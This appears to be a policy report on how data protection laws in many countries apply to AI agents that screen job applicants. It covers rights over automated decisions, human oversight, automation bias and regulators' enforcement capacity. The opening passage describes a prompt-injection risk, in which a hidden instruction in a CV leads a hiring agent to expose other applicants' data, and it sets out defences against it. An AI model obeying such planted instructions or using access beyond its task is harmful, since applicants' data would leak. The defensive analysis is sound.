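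The hiring agent breaks this rule. It reads CVs written by strangers, has access to other applicants' data and sends rejections by itself. The employer could reduce the danger by processing each application in a separate run, with access only to that applicant's file. A hidden instruction in one CV could not then expose other applicants' data. The AEPD points out that the rule mainly concerns security, so an agent that follows it may still collect too much data or use it for the wrong purpose.

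*Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that recent defences against prompt injection work outside the model and restrict what an agent may do with the data it reads. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a design that filters incoming and outgoing information, and reports that the filtering reduced successful attacks and leaks without making the agent less useful.

An outside permission system can still grant too much access if an attacker influences the description of the task, as Noyan warns about his own system. The system should therefore set permissions based on the user's original request, before the agent opens any outside content. The company should also keep untrusted content out of the agent's long-term memory, because the agent could otherwise follow a hidden instruction in a later task, when it has access to different data.

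## What human oversight the laws require

Access controls limit what an AI agent can read and do, but they don't give a rejected job applicant anyone to appeal to. Whether she can appeal depends on the rules on automated decisions, which vary far more between countries than the rules on what purposes data can be used for.

### From a right to refuse to no right at all

A law may let people refuse an automated decision, contest it, have it reviewed or have it explained, and may require the organisation to tell them that a machine made it. Some laws provide none of these five protections.

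| Law | Rights over a solely automated decision | Must a human reconsider it? | Notice without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Review, explanation | No | Only general information about the processing |
| India | None | No | No |
| South Korea | Refuse (with exceptions), review, explanation | Only after a valid refusal, if the person asks | On the company's website |
| China | Refuse, explanation | Not expressly | General duty of transparency |
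| Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong | None | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Contest, human intervention, information about the decision | Yes, on request | Yes |
| Dubai's financial centre | Refuse (with exceptions), evidence about the system | Yes, after a valid objection | Yes |
| Nigeria | Refuse (with exceptions), contest | Yes, on request | Before collecting the data |
| Kenya | Refuse (with exceptions), new decision, explanation | Yes, on request | In writing after each significant decision |
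| South Africa | Refuse (with exceptions), contest, explanation | No | No |

A right to contest an automated decision can protect people at least as well as a right to refuse one. China's right to refuse has no exception for consent or contracts, but an employer could respond to a refusal by having another program make the decision. The UK generally lets employers automate rejections, but applicants can insist on human intervention.

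The other four depend on notice, even though it seems the weakest of the five. A South African applicant rejected by an agent can respond to the decision only if she somehow finds out that an agent made it.

### Chile, Turkey, Québec and Australia

Chile's Law 21.719, in force since 1 December 2026, is close to the EU model. Article 8 bis lets people object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, except where the decision is necessary for a contract, made with their express consent or based on another law. Even then, the organisation must provide an explanation, human intervention and a review on request. A Chilean employer that relies on consent must therefore still provide human intervention for a rejected applicant, which a South Korean employer may not have to do. The article refers to decisions "based on" automated processing, without the word "solely", so a manager's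 quick approval is less likely to exempt a decision.

Turkey's right is narrower. *Turkish Data Protection Law numbered 6698 (English Translation)* (Kaya, 2016) translates it as a right to object when analysis "solely through automated systems" produces a result against the person. The law firm Köksal notes that this is not a general right to avoid automated decisions. The company has 30 days to accept the objection or give reasons for refusing, and the person can then complain to the data protection board. The provision does not require a human to consider the objection.

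The Turkish regulator added advice on agents on 12 March 2026. It warns that an agent with unclear instructions and little supervision may process data in unforeseen ways (Çetin Kumkumoğlu, 2026, *Personal Data Protection Authority Has Published The Agentic AI Guideline*). According to Mondaq, organisations should define in advance which data an agent may access, what it may do and at which stages a human can intervene. Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people should stay involved after the agent is in use. The guideline creates no new rights for the people an agent makes decisions about.

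Section 12.1 of Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993) gives people unusually strong rights to information about automated decisions, but no right to refuse them. A company must tell the person that a decision was solely automated by the time it announces the result. On request, it must disclose the data it used, the reasons, and the main factors and parameters. The person can also submit observations to an employee who can review the decision, but that employee doesn't have to change anything. The section applies to decisions of any significance, including refusals of a discount or a job.

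Australia's new duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, only requires an organisation to state in its privacy policy which kinds of significant decisions its computer programs make or substantially contribute to, and which kinds of personal data they use. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), acknowledges in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) that the duty gives people no right to contest a decision and no individual notice. Western Australia's law, which has covered automated decisions since July 2026, requires notice, information on request and a way to ask for human intervention.

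The Australian duty is broader than the other rules in that it can apply even when a person makes the final decision, as the law firm HopgoodGanim notes in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. An employer could not avoid it by having a manager sign off on the agent's ranking. The duty also covers decisions made after the start date using data collected earlier, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*. The OAIC published *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* in September 2026 to help organisations prepare.

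Publishing general information about automated decisions may still achieve little. In October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only about four (17%) disclosed doing so under an older publication duty. It could not tell whether most of the others automated any decisions. A rejected job applicant who finds the right paragraph in a privacy policy will learn that the employer uses a ranking program, but not how it ranked her.

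### Which of an agent's steps is the decision?

Most of these rights apply to a "decision", and an agent may take hundreds of steps in one task. Suppose the hiring agent copies dates from the CVs, checks qualifications in a public register, scores each applicant, shortlists the best 20 and emails rejections to the other 380. A manager then interviews the 20. The employer could say that the manager's choice was the decision and that everything before it was preparation.

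In its paper, the OAIC gives the example of a spreadsheet formula that turns a date of birth into an age. The formula may be directly related to a decision, but it is not a key factor in it. A formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline to help staff decide whom to answer first is both directly related to that decision and a key factor in it. By the same reasoning, scoring a job applicant is a key factor in the hiring decision, while copying dates from the applicant's CV is only preparation.

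That test identifies the steps that matter, but a person who wants to contest the outcome also needs to know which step decided her case. For the 380 applicants left off the shortlist, it was the shortlisting, because nobody looked at them afterwards and the emails only announced the result. For the 20 on the shortlist, it was probably the manager's choice, unless the manager simply hired whoever had the highest score. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which held that a credit agency's score could itself be the automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. The judgment doesn't bind courts outside the EU, but many of them apply laws with similar wording.

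Small steps can still decide a case. For example, the agent might find no licence for an applicant because the register lists her under a previous surname, and so give her 68 points instead of 74 when the cut-off is 70. The failed search would not be a decision about her in any ordinary sense, and no law in the table would let her contest it separately. She would have to contest the shortlist, and the employer could explain the result properly only if it had kept a record of the search.

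A decision is harder still to identify when the agent does nothing. Australia's law counts a refusal or failure to decide as a decision, which would cover an application the agent never opens. The OAIC also asked for views on a job site that promotes an engineering vacancy mainly to men, so that a female graduate never sees it. She has not applied, and nobody has rejected her. It would still make sense to treat this as a decision, because the site used data about her to determine which jobs she could find. Otherwise, an employer could avoid its duties to applicants by using an agent to choose who gets to apply.

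### Does approving 380 rejections count?

A manager who approves 380 rejections in one minute spends about 0.16 seconds on each. She cannot have read the applications, so her approval is not meaningful by any sensible standard. Even if she chose the criteria, that was a decision about the vacancy, and it does not help an applicant to whom the agent applied them wrongly.

Reviewing in batches can be reasonable when the reason for rejection is a plain fact. Suppose 150 of the applicants lack a driving licence that the job legally requires, and the agent gave the other 230 low scores. Checking the licences takes ten seconds per person, or 25 minutes. Reading the other applications for three minutes each takes 11.5 hours. The whole review takes about a day and a half of work, which is a modest amount of time for filling a post.

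The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) is the nearest thing to an international standard on the question. The Assembly brings together more than 140 data protection authorities from over 90 countries, and only the US Federal Trade Commission abstained, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025). The resolution isn't binding, but its sponsors include the regulators of South Korea and Hong Kong. It names six considerations, which an employer could turn into questions about its manager:

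| Consideration | What it involves | Question for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Real control, without fear of repercussions | Can she overrule the agent freely? |
| Clarity of role | Knowing whether she assesses a decision, accepts or rejects a recommendation, or weighs it with other evidence | Does she know that the emails go out once she clicks? |
| Knowledge and expertise | Understanding the subject, the system's limits and her own possible bias | Does she know that the agent can confuse people with the same name? |
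| Resources | Enough time, a reasonable workload and the relevant information | Does she have the day and a half, and can she telephone an applicant? |
| Timing and effectiveness | A chance to act before the decision has its effects | Does she see the rejections before the applicants do? |
| Evaluation and accountability | Judging her on her diligence, not on the outcome | Does her bonus depend on clearing the queue quickly? |

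The resolution distinguishes oversight, which runs through the whole process, from review after the event. Under the resolution, oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if help comes only once the person has felt the effects. Several of the laws above fit this standard poorly, because in Brazil, the UK and Québec an applicant can challenge a rejection only after receiving it.

When decisions are too numerous or too fast to check individually, the Global Privacy Assembly suggests alternatives such as examining a sample. Sampling can reveal a faulty system, but it does little for each person. If the agent wrongly rejected 19 of the 380, a random sample of 20 would contain one of those 19 on average, and about a third of samples would contain none. The employer would have to check all the rejections if it found a single error, and with only 380 it has no good reason to sample instead of checking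 them all from the start.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

A reviewer with enough time may still accept a wrong recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when it was right and 45% when it was wrong.

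Something similar happens in recruitment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI models. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, the participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, the participants did too in up to 90% of cases. A human reviewer may therefore pass on an agent's discrimination while appearing to check for it.

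People can review an agent's work less carefully and less accurately when the agent is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs each, with AI recommendations that were better for some recruiters than for others. Recruiters who received the better recommendations put in less effort and assessed the applications less accurately than those who received the poorer ones. As agents improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder for a person to notice.

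None of these experiments involved an agent that had searched several databases before making its recommendation. A reviewer would have more to check in that case, so there is little reason to expect better results. The findings support having reviewers form a view of the application before they see the agent's score. They also support what the Global Privacy Assembly calls "secret shopping", in which the organisation slips incorrect decisions into the queue to see whether reviewers notice them. If an employer planted ten unjustified rejections and its reviewers approved all ten, it would know that its human oversight was not working.

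The resolution adds that human oversight cannot fix a system that is badly designed or unsuitable for the task. An employer whose reviewer keeps overruling the agent should stop using it to reject applicants.

### What a deployer has to build

Together, the laws and the evidence point to four measures. Only parts of them are legal duties:

| Measure | Where the law requires it | What is only advice |
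|---|---|---|
| Human approval before significant or irreversible acts | Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Chile and Dubai's financial centre, for significant decisions without an exception; the UK, for most that use sensitive data | Approval for payments, deletions and most messages |
| Logs that can reconstruct a decision | India from May 2027 and Québec, which both set a minimum of one year for certain records; indirectly, wherever people can demand an explanation | A record of every search, source and tool |
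| Someone with authority to reverse the decision | The UK, Nigeria, Kenya, Chile and Dubai's financial centre; South Korea after some refusals; Québec requires someone able to review it | Training, enough time and protection from reprisals |
| A route for complaints | India from May 2027, South Korea, Québec and Turkey, among others | An answer before someone else gets the job |

Approval works only if the agent cannot act without it. The hiring agent should place its rejections in a queue, and the email system should send each one only after a reviewer has opened that applicant's file. Approval requests should also be rare enough that the reviewer keeps reading them.

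Section 11 of Québec's Act requires companies to keep the personal data behind a decision for at least a year. To explain what an agent did, the employer would also need to record what each source returned, how the agent arrived at the score and who approved the result, because the agent's own account of its reasons may be unreliable. In the missing licence case, a log entry showing an empty search result would reveal the mistake within minutes.

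The reviewer who handles a challenge needs to be able in practice to put an applicant back on the shortlist without having to ask the agent's supplier to change the software. She should preferably not be the manager who approved the rejection. The Global Privacy Assembly stresses that a reviewer needs the relevant information and no more, so she shouldn't see an illness that the agent inferred about the applicant.

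The employer could state in the rejection email that an agent assessed the application, and name a person to contact with complaints. Waiting a week before making an offer would also help, because a successful complaint is of little use once the job is filled, though none of the laws requires the wait. An employer that recruits in several countries could apply all four measures everywhere. This would be easier than running a different process for each law, and would mainly require the reviewer's time and the extra week.

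### Harm without personal data

All of these duties apply only when the agent uses data about a person. Turkey's law, in Kaya's translation, applies to people "whose personal data are processed" and to those who process the data. The other laws have much the same scope, except that South Africa's also protects companies.

Suppose a retail chain lets an agent decide which shops to close, and the agent picks one based on rent and sales figures. Thirty employees lose their jobs. They can't demand an explanation or a human review under data protection law because the agent used no data about them, although employment law may help them. If the agent had selected the thirty from their performance records, most of the rights in this section could apply.

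The distinction between personal data and everything else also matters for accidents. An agent that wipes a customer database has probably caused a breach of the duty to keep personal data secure. If it wipes the designs for a bridge or cancels a hospital's order for oxygen, the damage may be far worse, but data protection law hardly applies, and contract law, negligence or safety rules would have to deal with it. Human approval before irreversible acts would be just as useful in those cases, but any duty on the deployer to provide it would have to come from those other laws.

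## Whether regulators can enforce these laws against agents

A careless deployer has little reason to follow these laws unless it is likely to be penalized for breaking them. Several of the laws allow fines of 2% to 10% of turnover, but the regulators have few investigators, who are already busy with hacked databases. A large fine is therefore much more likely after a huge leak than after an AI agent quietly misuses job applicants' data.

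### What the regulators have to work with

Official figures are hard to compare because regulators count different things. The table lists Singapore, the UK, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa as "missing" because it has no comparable figures for them, not because their figures are zero.

| Country | Staff | Budget | Caseload | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No permanent staff of its own (2025); 213 temporary staff due in 2026 | Missing | No penalty cases concluded in 2025, six in 2024 | Missing |
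| India | No Board members (14 November 2026) | Missing | The Board cannot yet decide cases | None under the new Act, whose penalties start in May 2027 |
| South Korea | 31 investigators for 37 posts (October 2026) | 72.9 billion won (2026); 99.6 billion proposed for 2027 | 1,019 breach reports (January to October 2026) | 624.681 billion won (June 2026) |
| Japan | Missing | Missing | 2,094 reports of unauthorised access (1 April to 16 October 2026) | None, because the surcharge is not yet in force |

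Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, has relied mainly on staff borrowed from other public bodies. According to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), it took an average of 474 days to decide the three penalty cases it concluded in 2023, and 609 days for the six it concluded in 2024. The lack of decisions in 2025 is partly because few cases were still open. The ANPD has 200 new specialist posts to fill, but it has to enforce a new law on protecting children online as well as the LGPD.

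Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September 2026 and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Some incidents are counted twice because a company and its processor may both report them. The PPC's helpline handled 25,158 enquiries in fiscal 2025, about half of them questions about the law. The PPC wants a chatbot to answer basic questions because its staff struggle to record complaints in detail. A detailed complaint may be the only sign a regulator gets that an agent has misused someone's data.

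### South Korea's investigators and the Coupang fine

The PIPC received 167 breach reports in 2022, 447 in 2025 and 1,019 in the first ten months of 2026, according to Choi Hyo-kyung (최, 2026), in *개인정보위, 대형 유출 '중요사건'으로 묶는다*, and Yoo (유, 2026), in *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*. It had about 31 investigators throughout, so the number of reports per investigator rose from roughly five in 2022 to 33 in the first ten months of 2026.

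The government approved six more investigators in December 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea regulator creates privacy-incident prevention unit, expands investigator ranks* (2025). Ten months later the PIPC still had only 31, and few of them were senior enough to lead a large case. Ahn reports that the PIPC's chair, Song Kyung-hee, said on 7 December 2026 that the number would rise early in 2027, but did not say by how many.

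The cases the PIPC decided in the first half of 2026 took an average of 369 days. It now aims to finish major cases within 12 months, ordinary ones within six and minor ones within three. A case is major if it affects at least a million people, causes great public concern or involves the hacking of an important public system. A case about a hiring agent that misused the data of 400 applicants would rarely qualify. This ranking is a sensible way to ration investigators, but it gives low priority to the kind of harm an agent is most likely to cause.

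In June 2026 the PIPC fined the online retailer Coupang 624.681 billion won ($409 million), the largest data protection fine in South Korea's history. Choi Seung-hun (2026) reports in *PIPC Imposes Record Fine of Up to 625 Billion Won on Coupang* that 423.575 billion won was for a leak affecting about 37.56 million people. The other 201.106 billion was for recording, without a legal basis, what 11.17 million members did on other companies' websites and apps. This second part is more relevant to agents because it punishes unlawful collection rather than poor security.

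Investigators also found that Coupang's logistics subsidiary had kept a list of journalists it did not want to employ. This part of the case is closest to the hiring example, but the PIPC fined the subsidiary only 248 million won, less than a thousandth of Coupang's fine.

Coupang's fine is more than eight times the PIPC's 2026 budget. The company plans to challenge it, according to *Coupang Inc hit with record 624.7 billion won fine over data breach* (Park, 2026), so the PIPC may have to defend it in court. The PIPC had only 200 million won for litigation in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission Facing Google and Meta... Litigation Budget Only 200 Million Won*. It has asked for 1.6 billion won for 2027, according to Money Today's *Personal Information Protection Commission's budget for next year stands at 99.6 billion* (2026), but that would have to cover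 every lawsuit against the PIPC, not just Coupang's.

### How large a fine could be

The table shows the most a company could have to pay if it earned $2 billion a year, all in the country whose law applies. It uses round exchange rates of 5 reais and 100 rupees to the dollar.

| Country | Maximum fine under the law | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2% of turnover in Brazil, but no more than R$50 million per violation | $10 million per violation |
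| India, from May 2027 | 2.5 billion rupees for poor security, 500 million for most other breaches | $25 million or $5 million |
| South Korea | 3% of turnover, or 10% in the worst cases | $60 million or $200 million |
| Japan | No fine yet; the surcharge will depend on what the company gained | Depends on the gain |
| Singapore | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher | $200 million |
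| United Kingdom | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $80 million |
| Nigeria | 10 million naira or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is higher | $40 million |
| Kenya | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | Less than $50,000 |
| South Africa | 10 million rand | Less than $1 million |

Brazil's 2% fine would come to $40 million, but the cap reduces it to $10 million. The cap lowers the fine only for companies that earn more than $500 million. If the cap had applied to Coupang, and the leak and the tracking had each counted as one violation, the maximum fine would have been R$100 million (about $20 million), a twentieth of what Coupang was told to pay.

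India's maximum fine is the same for every company. South Korea's ordinary maximum, 3% of turnover, is higher than India's only for companies that earn more than about $833 million. A recruitment agency earning $5 million could in theory be fined five times its turnover in India, although the Act requires the Board to consider whether a penalty is proportionate.

South Korea's 10% rule took effect on 11 September 2026, too late to apply to Coupang. Shin & Kim explain that it covers companies that repeat a violation within three years, intentionally or through gross negligence, and serious incidents that harm at least 10 million people. An employer with 400 applicants could meet only the first condition.

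Regulators rarely impose the maximum. Song said even 3% is hard to reach in practice, because the PIPC must consider mitigating factors. Coupang's fine was 1.4% of its 2025 revenue, according to Reuters' *South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty* (2026). Most fines are far smaller. When the PIPC reviewed 200 of its fines, it found that 107 were for 100 million won (about $65,000) or less. Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Leaks Surge 46% Last Year... Fines Soar 2.7 Times* (2026) reports that the PIPC imposed 40 fines totalling 167.7 billion won in 2025, but SK Telecom's fine accounted for 80% of that total.

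Fines based on turnover also depend heavily on company size. The Korea Times (2026) notes that the matchmaking company Duo received a far lighter penalty than Coupang, although Duo had leaked highly sensitive data. A small employer whose agent infers an applicant's illness could likewise receive a small fine, even if the inference seriously harms the applicant.

As with Japan's surcharge, the chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If the $2 billion company saves $1 million by not restricting its agent, a possible $60 million fine makes that unprofitable on average only if the chance of having to pay it is above one in 60. For a fine at Brazil's cap, the chance would have to be above one in ten.

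### Why an agent's violations are hard to find

None of the major cases described here concerned actions an AI agent planned and carried out by itself. Coupang's case was about a leak and the tracking of its members, Nigeria's case against Meta about advertising, and Kenya's Worldcoin case about iris scans. Brazil's orders on Grok came closest because they dealt with images that an AI system produced, but users had asked for them. These cases therefore give little indication of how a regulator would treat a company whose agent broke the law by doing something nobody had asked for.

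A regulator would first have to learn of the violation. A leak often becomes known when customers' data turns up somewhere it should not be, but an applicant rejected because of a wrong inference sees only a rejection email and may not know that she can ask questions. In a 2025 survey by South Korea's PIPC, 37.4% of adults said they knew about rights such as access and correction, according to Digital Today. In Japan, only about 20% of people know roughly what the data protection law contains, according to the PPC (2026). The company's own staff may not notice the problem either, because private companies in the South Korean survey had an average of 0.34 dedicated privacy staff.

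Even after a complaint, most of the evidence is in the deployer's own logs. Coupang manually deleted about five months of web access logs after the PIPC had ordered it to preserve evidence. It also lost some application logs because it failed to switch off a policy that deleted logs after six months. An employer with a similar policy could lose an agent's logs without meaning to hide anything. If an applicant complains in the seventh month, there may be no way to reconstruct why the agent rejected her.

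Even an intact log may not reveal a violation. Yoo reports that in South Korea's private sector, misuse of valid access through stolen accounts or keys now causes about as many leaks as traditional website weaknesses. An agent that uses data for the wrong purpose leaves similar traces, because the log shows an authorised account opening a file it was allowed to open. To identify the violation, an investigator also needs the agent's instructions and a record of what it did with the file.

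That information may be spread across several companies. In the hiring example, the employer has the emails, the agent's supplier may have the record of its plan, the model company may have the text it processed, and a search service may have the queries. Each could blame another for the mistake. An investigator already handling 33 breach reports is unlikely to question four companies about one rejected applicant.

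Some of these companies will be abroad. Coupang's American parent is listed in New York, but the PIPC was able to fine the South Korean company that runs the business. Even so, the case led to a diplomatic dispute with the US, according to Fortune's *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach* (2026). If a model company has no local business, the regulator can act only against the local deployer, which can stop using the agent but cannot correct the model.

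### Tools that need fewer investigators

The quickest tool is an order to stop, like the one Brazil used against Meta. An order can also be narrow. For example, a regulator could forbid the hiring agent to search the web or send rejections, but let it keep sorting CVs. The regulator would still need to know what the agent was doing.

Compulsory audits like those in India's and Nigeria's rules could help with that, because the company has to look for problems and pay for the search. But the company chooses what to show the auditor, and someone at the regulator has to read the report. Certification, as in Dubai's financial centre, has similar weaknesses. A certificate can also go out of date quickly, since a new model or tool may change what an agent does.

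Inspections before anything has gone wrong would be better targeted. The PIPC gained a seven-person unit for such inspections in December 2025, and in 2026 it began regular checks in areas that affect people's daily lives. Seven people cannot visit every employer, but they could examine the few suppliers whose hiring agents many employers use, and so find a fault that affects thousands of applicants.

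Private lawsuits don't need investigators, but the person suing often has to prove what happened inside the company. *개보위원장 "개인신용정보 유출에 무거운 책임감"* (안 and 최, 2026) reports that South Korea plans to make companies carry most of the burden of proof when people claim damages for a data leak. Extending this to automated decisions would help a rejected job applicant much more than raising the maximum fine, because the employer would have to produce the logs or lose the case. The applicant might still decide that the likely compensation isn't worth a lawsuit.

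The PIPC also wants to fine companies that hide or destroy evidence, and to keep fining those that refuse to cooperate until they do. Companies would then gain less by losing their logs. The fine for destroying evidence would have to be large, though, because a company that expects to pay billions of won for a violation may prefer to delete the proof and pay a smaller fine.

Rewarding insiders who report violations may be the best way to enforce these laws against agents, since a recruiter or an engineer can see what an applicant cannot. The PIPC's budget proposal for 2027 included 9.4 billion won to reward people who report leaks. Ahn reports that the money has been approved but that the scheme, which is also meant to expose cover-ups and destroyed evidence, still lacks a legal basis. To help with the hiring agent, the scheme would have to cover unlawful use of data as well as leaks.

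Regulators can also share the work. On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people, according to *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks of AI-Generated Imagery* (2026), published by Malta's regulator, the IDPC. The authorities called for safeguards against misuse and a quick way to have harmful images removed. The statement is not binding and imposes no fines, but a company that faces the same demands from 61 authorities has less reason to wait for each of them to act.

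The Global Privacy Assembly's working group on enforcement coordinated the statement. In June, officials from South Korea, the UK, Brazil, Croatia and Ghana compared their AI policies at an online meeting for this group and the Assembly's AI group. The organisers planned a second meeting, on AI investigations, for later in 2026, according to the PIPC (2026). Shared testing would be a useful next step. One well-equipped regulator could examine a widely sold hiring agent and share its findings with regulators that cannot afford the testing. Each regulator would still need the local employer's logs, because two employers can give the same agent very different instructions and access.
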